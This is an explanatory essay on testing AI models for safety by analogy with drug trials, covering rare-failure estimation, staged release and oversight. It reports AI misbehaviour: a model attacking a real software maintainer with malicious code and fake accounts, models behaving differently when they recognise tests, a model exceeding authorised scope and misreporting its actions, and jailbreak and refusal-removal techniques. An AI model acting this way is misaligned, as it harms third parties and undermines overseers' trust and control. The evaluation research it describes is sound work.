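In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave AI models access to the real internet while testing whether they could break into a simulated computer network. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those runs involved its model Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it.

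The model's written reasoning had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using replays published in October. During long tasks, models work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. Another program simulated the internet, so the replays could not harm anyone. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

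After about four added statements about the maintainer, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of its task. Yet with all 16 statements in the summary, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with an interval from about 3 to 31%). The explicit instruction therefore greatly reduced how often it attacked, while the statements about the maintainer had almost no effect.

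A model's answers to questions can be a poor surrogate for its behaviour. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked under conditions where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

A similar comparison could show whether a model does worse work for some purposes than for others. Researchers could give it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. If it completed fewer of the safety tasks, the framing might be the cause, but those tasks might also be harder. Researchers could check by giving both sets to other models. If the others did equally well on both, difficulty would be an unlikely explanation.

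### Evaluation awareness as a failure of blinding

Patients who work out which arm of a trial they are in may report their symptoms differently. Similarly, an AI model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for this problem in an experiment with 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often its reasoning correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

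| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Under 10% |

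Awareness can bias these figures in either direction. A model that treats its targets as imaginary may attack more often than it would in reality, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high. A model that suspects a test of its conduct may attack less often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models scored better because they are better behaved or because they are better at recognising the test.

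The figure for GPT-5.5 is not very reassuring either, because when the model did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles. It might have attacked if doing so had been easier.

Analysing only the runs in which a model showed no suspicion of being tested leaves less data and can bias the result. Suppose a model attacks in none of 100 scenarios but recognises 60 of them as tests. The other 40 give an upper bound of about 7% on the attack rate, compared with 3% if all 100 could be used. Dropping runs because of how the model behaved is also like dropping patients from a trial because they stopped taking their pills, since the remaining runs may not be representative. The scenarios that a model fails to recognise may be the ones that tempt it less to attack.

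A model may also recognise a test without saying so. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said in 45% of its answers that it was a test of its conduct, although the question itself may have prompted some of them. More realistic tests would help, but AISI's incident shows that it is dangerous to achieve this by connecting models to the real internet.

### When models change faster than trials finish

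A drug stays the same during a trial, but companies replace AI models every few months, so by the time a trial of an AI system ends, hardly anyone may still be using the version it tested. Two new models came out during the laboratory trial. In METR's first trial, the 16 programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. In the second, the 10 who returned took 18% less time with AI, though that figure is unreliable.

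Hong and colleagues dealt with this partly by letting participants switch to new models as they appeared. The trial therefore estimated the effect of access to the leading models of that summer. In 2025 an article in *npj Digital Medicine* proposed a more ambitious approach, "dynamic deployment", in which a medical AI system keeps changing while researchers monitor its effects. Such a study evaluates how developers update the system as much as it evaluates any single version.

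Researchers can also reuse data from earlier trials. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE for programs that identify patients at high risk. Suppose a trial of a new program needs 1,000 high-risk patients, half of whom will get an extra scan. If the old program would have flagged 466 of them, researchers can use the results of 466 similar patients from the old program's trial, because both programs would have given the same advice. They need to recruit only the 534 whom the new program alone would flag.

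The saving depends on how much the two programs agree. When both programs were built to predict breast cancer risk, 46.6% of the patients in the new program's top 5% were also in the old program's. In simulated trials, this overlap cut enrolment by the same proportion and saved more than $2.8 million. But when the old program had been built to assess breast density, the overlap was only 2.5%.

BRIDGE is safer than using past patients only as a control group, because the data it reuses come from both arms of a randomised trial. It still requires that nothing has changed in the patients, the treatment, the way researchers measure outcomes or doctors' willingness to follow the program's advice. If doctors have learned to trust AI since the first trial, the old results could be misleading.

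The method would be very hard to extend to chatbots. A risk program either flags a patient or doesn't, so researchers can tell exactly where two versions agree. Two chatbots rarely give the same answer, and a user's next question depends on the previous answer. An uplift trial of a new model therefore needs new participants.

An old trial's usefulness also depends on what it found. If a model gave novices dangerous help, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably would too. But if the model gave them little help, as in the laboratory trial, its successor could still give much more.

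## Estimating rare failures of an AI model before release

Suppose testers send a new AI model 10,000 prompts and get no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Most drugs reach the market with a much weaker guarantee. But people send the most popular models billions of prompts a day. At one billion a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 dangerous answers daily. To lower that limit to one a day, testers would need to send three billion prompts without getting a dangerous answer.

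The expected number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies failure rates by the expected number of queries, using three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts gibberish.

The rule is valid only if tests can be treated like tosses of a coin. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives three conditions for treating software tests this way: the tests must be independent draws from real use, the system must stay the same, and whoever judges the results must be accurate. All three are hard to meet with language models.

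### Prompts that match real use

Testers often choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble. This works well for finding faults but gives a poor estimate of how often users will meet them. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

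A model's failure rate depends on the mix of questions users ask, even when none are deliberately difficult. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, the model would get about 13% of them wrong. With those proportions reversed, it would get about 41% wrong.

OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by testing new models on old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI judge counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real conversations after the model's release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.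 In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The model was also far less likely to identify the simulated conversations as tests than it was with the difficult prompts.

The method has been less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were on average no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test software and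 the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. Changes in what people asked mattered less.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Estimates based on a public collection from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for estimates based on recent private data.

### Clustered prompts

Testers often write a few hundred templates and generate many variations of each. If a model handles one variation safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra variation adds little information. Testers correct for this with the formula that researchers use for trials that randomise whole villages. They divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of variations on each template and ρ measures how similar their results are.

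Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 50 variations on each of 200 templates, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, so the test is equivalent to about 926 independent prompts. The upper limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 32 in 10,000, which would allow 3.2 million failures a day at a billion requests a day. The testers would need new templates, because more variations would hardly help. Even 5,000 variations of each template, a million prompts in all, would be equivalent to only about 1,000 independent prompts.

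*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends this correction for safety tests, although it is only approximate for rare failures. Testers also can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary, so they have to use a value from milder failures or an earlier model.

The loss is often large where researchers have measured ρ. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers to 120 prompts gave as much information as about 407 independent answers. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9. Its questions give as much information as about 130 independent ones, which widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

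Published safety results don't always give enough detail for this correction. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response in 4 cases among 328 test prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes similar problems with results of zero. One OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, and one from Anthropic counted tasks at which the model had 30 attempts each, so neither number can be used directly in the rule of three.

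Failures can also cluster around details that no tester would think important. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small models huge numbers of variations on school arithmetic problems. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test that left out 2/7 would have put the model's error rate at about a fifth of its true value. After release, such a fault affects everyone who asks that question, because they are all using copies of the same model. By contrast, a drug that injures one patient usually spares most others, because patients differ.

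### A fixed model and a reliable judge

An estimate applies only to the version tested, which, as Zhao points out, includes the standing instructions, safety filters and connected tools as well as the model. In OpenAI's data, hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. Rates typically changed more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was adjusting its instructions and other settings at the same time.

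Dangerous answers that the judge misses raise the upper limit on the failure rate, as missed cases do in a drug trial. Asking the same AI judge repeatedly does little to help, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In one set of experiments in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer gave less information than two independent ratings would.

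False alarms are a bigger problem for rare failures than for common ones. Suppose a model gives a million answers, ten of them dangerous, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The testers will have about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real cases, so people will have to check every flagged answer. If the failure is deception, checking the answer may not be enough to detect it. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and that future models may learn to hide their intentions there.

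### Users who look for the failure

Some users of an AI model deliberately look for its failures and can publish what they find, whereas patients don't try to have rare reactions to a drug and can't pass them on to strangers. A prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards is called a **jailbreak**. Suppose one ordinary prompt in ten million produces dangerous instructions. At a billion prompts a day, that means 100 failures. If someone then posts a jailbreak that works half the time, and 20,000 people each try it once that day, there will be 10,000 more. Even if the testers' estimate for ordinary use was exactly right, it would have left out 99% of that day's failures.

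A persistent user may not need a jailbreak to get a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests in plain language. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers let its wording vary and made each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

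Developers have one advantage over drug companies. Once they learn of a jailbreak, they can try to block it for everyone at once, whereas a drug company can't change a pill that someone has already swallowed.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Running billions of tests before release is impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed this as a general problem for language models, which they call low probability estimation. They tested several methods on tiny models, using outputs that occurred between once in a billion and once in 100,000 runs. Each method could use about 65,000 runs, and they checked its estimates against the rates measured over four billion runs.

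The best methods searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output. Others extrapolated from the model's internal activity. These were less accurate, but they could in principle work even when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one source of error in such methods mainly makes them overestimate how likely rare events are.

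*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed for larger models at Anthropic. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the method uses each prompt's **elicitation probability**, the chance that a single answer will show the behaviour in question. A prompt that produces dangerous instructions in 3 of 1,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of about 0.003. Prompts can therefore differ greatly in risk even if none of them produces dangerous instructions on the first attempt.

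The more prompts people send, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them is likely to be. To forecast how fast it rises, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one known as the Gumbel distribution. If they do, and s(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

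s(n) ≈ A + B ln n

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in their test, extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release, and convert the result back into a probability:

p(n) = exp[−exp(−s(n))]

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. A line through those two points has A = −3.44 and B = 0.176, and gives these forecasts:

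| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

If the testers had asked each of the 1,000 prompts once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet among 100,000 prompts, the riskiest would cause a failure about one time in 60.

The same line can be used to forecast the share of prompts above some level of risk, or the chance of at least one failure when people send each prompt once. That chance is

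1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

and it can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of one in 100,000, it is 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000, and in some tests with 500,000. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table converts their average errors, which they measured in powers of ten, into factors:

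| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | about 50 | about 250 |
| Share of prompts above a given risk | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | about 20 | about 330 |

Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This share rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so the method overestimates the risk more often than it underestimates it.

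An average error of a factor of 50 is large for a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The method is still useful as a warning because it can predict failures that never occurred in testing. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute, rather than the probability of any dangerous answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a revealing keyword. The average error in that experiment was a factor of about 1.5.

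Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for up to roughly a thousandfold increase in prompts, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has shown that it does, and a line based on ten prompts can easily have the wrong slope. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

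### Sampling from a model altered to fail

Estimating the probability that a prompt elicits a dangerous answer takes many samples if the answer appears only once in 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they draw them from a copy of the model altered to fail more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. The general technique is called **importance sampling**.

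To make the copy, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusing, and partly remove it. They then collect k answers from the copy and calculate

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

The sum runs over all the answers. For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if a judge finds it harmful and 0 if not, P(x) is its probability under the original model, and Q(x) is its probability under the copy.

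Suppose the copy gives 500 answers and 100 of them are harmful. If each harmful answer is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original model, the estimate is

(100 × 1/2,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000

With 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones at all.

If the copy differs too much from the original, most of its harmful answers are ones the original would almost never give, and the estimate depends on a few answers with very large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or use the copy to generate only the opening words and the original to generate the rest.

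Ordinary sampling needs about ten million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate. In one study, importance sampling of a model's answers produced estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to prompts instead, concentrating on the arithmetic problems most likely to cause errors. In their best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision.

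The estimates that took less computation also showed how much the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request for ways to spread xenophobia, but a 19% chance for one paraphrase of it. Testing only one wording of a request can therefore be very misleading.

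The researchers used 30% of the paraphrases to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%. But they appear to have divided the paraphrases at random, so both groups would have contained versions of the same request. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers of most leading models don't give to outsiders. The researchers tested it only on single replies from small models that don't reason before answering. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which can't confirm a probability far below one in 10,000.

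*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often rare behaviour occurs using only a model's answers. The method finds the prompts with the worst results, generates similar ones, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that only one prompt in 1,000 would cause. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But the prompts are artificial strings of words, and the researchers caution that the results are not rates of failure in real use.

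### Why these forecasts resemble Hy's law

Jones and colleagues predict failures from prompts that come close to causing them, much as Hy's law predicts liver failure from milder liver injuries. Both methods depend on a stable link between the more common outcome and the rare one.

The evidence for Hy's law is better in one respect, because its one-in-ten ratio comes from patients who died or needed a liver transplant, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. But AI researchers can check forecasts of less extreme failures in weeks, by running a larger test or looking at real conversations after release.

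The link does not always hold. Fialuridine, for example, often gave only a faint warning in patients' liver enzymes. An AI model could be equally misleading if it behaved unsafely only when a prompt contained a particular phrase. Every prompt without the phrase might have an elicitation probability close to zero, so the ten highest scores would not reveal the danger. Importance sampling can also fail if the altered copy rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the original would give. The estimate would be correct with unlimited samples, but with 500 it could be far too low.

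### Harms outside the estimates

A failure rate is most useful for harms that a society can tolerate in small numbers, and much less useful if one event would be a catastrophe. Suppose a model handles a billion requests a day, or 365 billion a year. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% a year, its failure rate would have to be below one in 36 trillion requests, and testers would need about 110 trillion independent prompts without a failure to establish that. Williams and colleagues give a less extreme example. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

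None of these methods can estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has defined, because the judge needs a definition of what to count. OpenAI therefore also searches conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, it examined about 700,000 replies and found none. Williams and colleagues assumed that the search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in more than about one reply in 35,000. At a billion replies a day, a failure just below that limit would still occur about 29,000 times daily.

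There is little evidence that the search works. When Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found calculator hacking, which was new at the time. But that is only one failure, and a fairly common one. A search that looks at single replies could easily miss harm that builds up over months of conversations, and old conversations can't show how a new model will use tools its predecessor didn't have.

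## Deciding whether an AI model may be released

Some failures of an AI model will appear only when people use it. A developer can limit the damage through **staged release**, giving the model to successively larger or less supervised groups and deciding at each step whether to continue. Drug researchers raise doses cautiously for the same reason.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company and one product, for up to a year at first, to gather evidence on whether to change the rule. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system picks from a short list of creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills. Automatic rules called hard stops exclude people under 18, pregnant women and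 anyone with severe acne.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Checks by doctors | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | None given |

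*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives shorter intervals than the table, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The state's own *Frequently Asked Questions* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy) matches the table.

To reach the next stage, the system must match the doctors' judgement 95% of the time, cause no serious adverse events and miss no hard stops. The state must also approve the move in writing. If a patient has a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. This works like a pausing rule, except that patients can still get treatment during the pause.

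The 95% target is a fairly good screen for common mistakes. If the state applies it to 100 prescriptions, a system that doctors would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has a 6% chance of passing, and one at 93% has a 29% chance. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. A system at exactly 96% would still fail about one time in five.

But agreement is a surrogate for good treatment. Doctors who see the AI's choice first may accept a prescription they would not have written themselves. A stricter test would have each doctor prescribe from the same photographs and answers before seeing the AI's choice. The pilot also has no control group, so it can't show whether patients' skin improves more or less than it would have under a dermatologist.

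The stages reveal little about rare harms. If none of 500 patients suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be 0.6%. The monthly sample is also unlikely to catch an occasional dangerous error. If the system issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and two are dangerous, a 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. The sample is much better at revealing a general decline. If agreement fell from 96% to 90%, doctors would disagree with about 20 of the 200 sampled prescriptions instead of 8.

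Patients are safe mainly because the state chose a task in which mistakes do limited damage. The office's policy is to be less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would be more harmful or harder to undo.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The parties can change the safety protocol if they all sign the amendment. The state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

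### A riskier pilot and a change of rule

Utah's earlier pilot involves more dangerous drugs. Since early 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for about 190 medicines. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

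The state later tightened the rule for leaving the first phase, which originally required 250 prescriptions in total and now requires 250 for each group of medicines. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, a clean record in any one group would have covered only 25 prescriptions, which is compatible with a harm rate of up to 11%. A clean record over 250 prescriptions lowers that limit to 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which had increased deaths in CAST.

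After about three months, doctors were still approving every renewal, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

Three months is too short to reveal some likely harms. The chair of the state's medical licensing board told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he often finds patients' circumstances have changed after six months. A blood thinner that was once appropriate can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. The head of the AI office replied that the system had been too cautious so far, often passing uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

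Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern in April. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and rejected the board's call to halt the pilot. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the board complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals. In a drug trial, an ethics committee with the same doubts could have withheld its approval.

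### Stages for a general-purpose model

A popular chatbot can complete a release stage much faster than a prescribing system. If a developer lets a new model answer 1% of a billion daily prompts, the model will answer ten million on the first day. A failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen about ten times that day, whereas a test of 10,000 prompts before release would have a 99% chance of missing it.

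Someone still has to notice those ten failures among ten million answers. Slow harms are also a problem. If the number of users doubles every week and a harm takes four weeks to come to light, 16 times as many people will be using the model by the time the developer learns of it. A small first group may also include none of the people who would work hardest to misuse the model.

While the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can return everyone to the previous version. If the developer publishes the model's **weights**, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and users can train it further to remove its safeguards. The developer then can't count failures. Publishing the weights is more like giving everyone a permanent gene-editing treatment than selling a pill, because the developer can't recall the copies.

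A developer can still proceed in stages before publishing the weights. It could run the model on its own computers for several months and test copies trained to ignore their safeguards. These tests would reveal some of what other people could do with the weights, though not everything they might think of later. Publication also has a safety benefit, because outside researchers can use methods that require access to a model's internal workings.

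Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. Carpenter and Ezell point out that thieves could copy an unreleased AI model and use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials harms hardly anyone. A decision about release may come too late, so they ask whether a regulator should also have to approve large training runs or the data centres that store the results.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

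OpenAI had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other whether it correctly reported what it had done.

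GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which is based on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. That would make the two failures more dangerous, because people who supervise a model less depend more on its own reports. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

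The decision resembles stopping a trial because its results have crossed a boundary for harm, except that OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published safety policies that describe dangerous abilities and the safeguards each ability would require, so some of their thresholds are set in advance, as stopping boundaries are. However, an AI company can rewrite its own policy, whereas a drug company normally needs an ethics committee's approval to change a trial's protocol.

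OpenAI's decision to cancel a launch is good evidence that it takes its tests seriously, because cancelling is expensive. It is weaker evidence that the threshold is set correctly, because outsiders heard about a model that failed but can't tell how close the released models came to failing.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible check, and it costs an AI developer much less than a comparable trial costs a drug company. Suppose the old model misreports its actions in 2% of tasks and the new one does so in 4%. Testers need about 1,140 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula for comparing two arms of a trial. A drug trial would need the same number of patients in each arm, but computers can run the tasks in parallel.

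If this is the only rule, though, standards can slip gradually. Suppose a developer accepts any model whose rate of misreporting is at most one percentage point higher than the previous model's. After five releases, the rate could have risen by five points even though each model met the rule. A fixed upper limit on the rate would prevent that.

Retesting creates another problem, much like repeated looks at a trial's results. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes small changes and tests five versions that are all equally bad, the chance that at least one passes is

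1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Worse, training a model until it passes a particular test may teach it to behave well only on that test. A developer can reduce both problems by keeping a separate set of tests for the final version and hiding them from the people who train it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The company let an outside group criticise this conclusion. METR, which also ran the trials of AI and programmers' productivity, published its review on 20 October.

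METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is correct, the reassurance will weaken as models improve, much as finding no harm at a low dose becomes less relevant when researchers raise the dose.

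METR had some of the access that a data monitoring committee has. It saw examples missing from the public version of the report, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR was reviewing an argument that the company had written, whereas a monitoring committee sees the results themselves and can ask for more.

The severity of METR's review is some evidence of its independence, although Anthropic could decline to invite METR again. METR also published its views, which drug committees seldom do.

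The biggest difference is how much power the reviewers have. A trial's monitoring committee also only advises, but it does so during the trial, and the sponsor still needs a regulator's approval afterwards. METR's review appeared about three months after the date to which Anthropic's claim applied. A review before release, with an agreed response if the reviewers are not satisfied, would be much closer to the medical model.

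### Reporting incidents

Drug sponsors must report serious unexpected reactions to regulators within 7 or 15 days. Some AI developers now have similar duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Utah sets a 24-hour limit for reporting severe adverse events, data breaches and critical system failures.

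Setting a deadline for reports is easier than agreeing on how to classify them. As with adverse events in drug trials, reports are hard to combine unless everyone uses the same categories, and Carpenter and Ezell expect such standards for AI to take considerable time and money to develop.

### The argument for drug-style approval

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed something similar to the US Senate: an agency that would license the most capable models and could take the licence away. The case for such a system rests on five premises:

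1. Tests before release can find serious harms.
2. The product is a definable unit.
3. Developers left alone test too little.
4. A regulator can see the testing.
5. Delay costs less than it saves.

Carpenter and Ezell consider finding harms through tests one of the weakest points in deciding whether to release an AI model. Drug regulators usually know what signs to look for, as with liver damage, but nobody has comparable indicators for AI catastrophes. Testers mostly study dangers they have already imagined. Banks did the same before 2008, and their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better in tests than in use.

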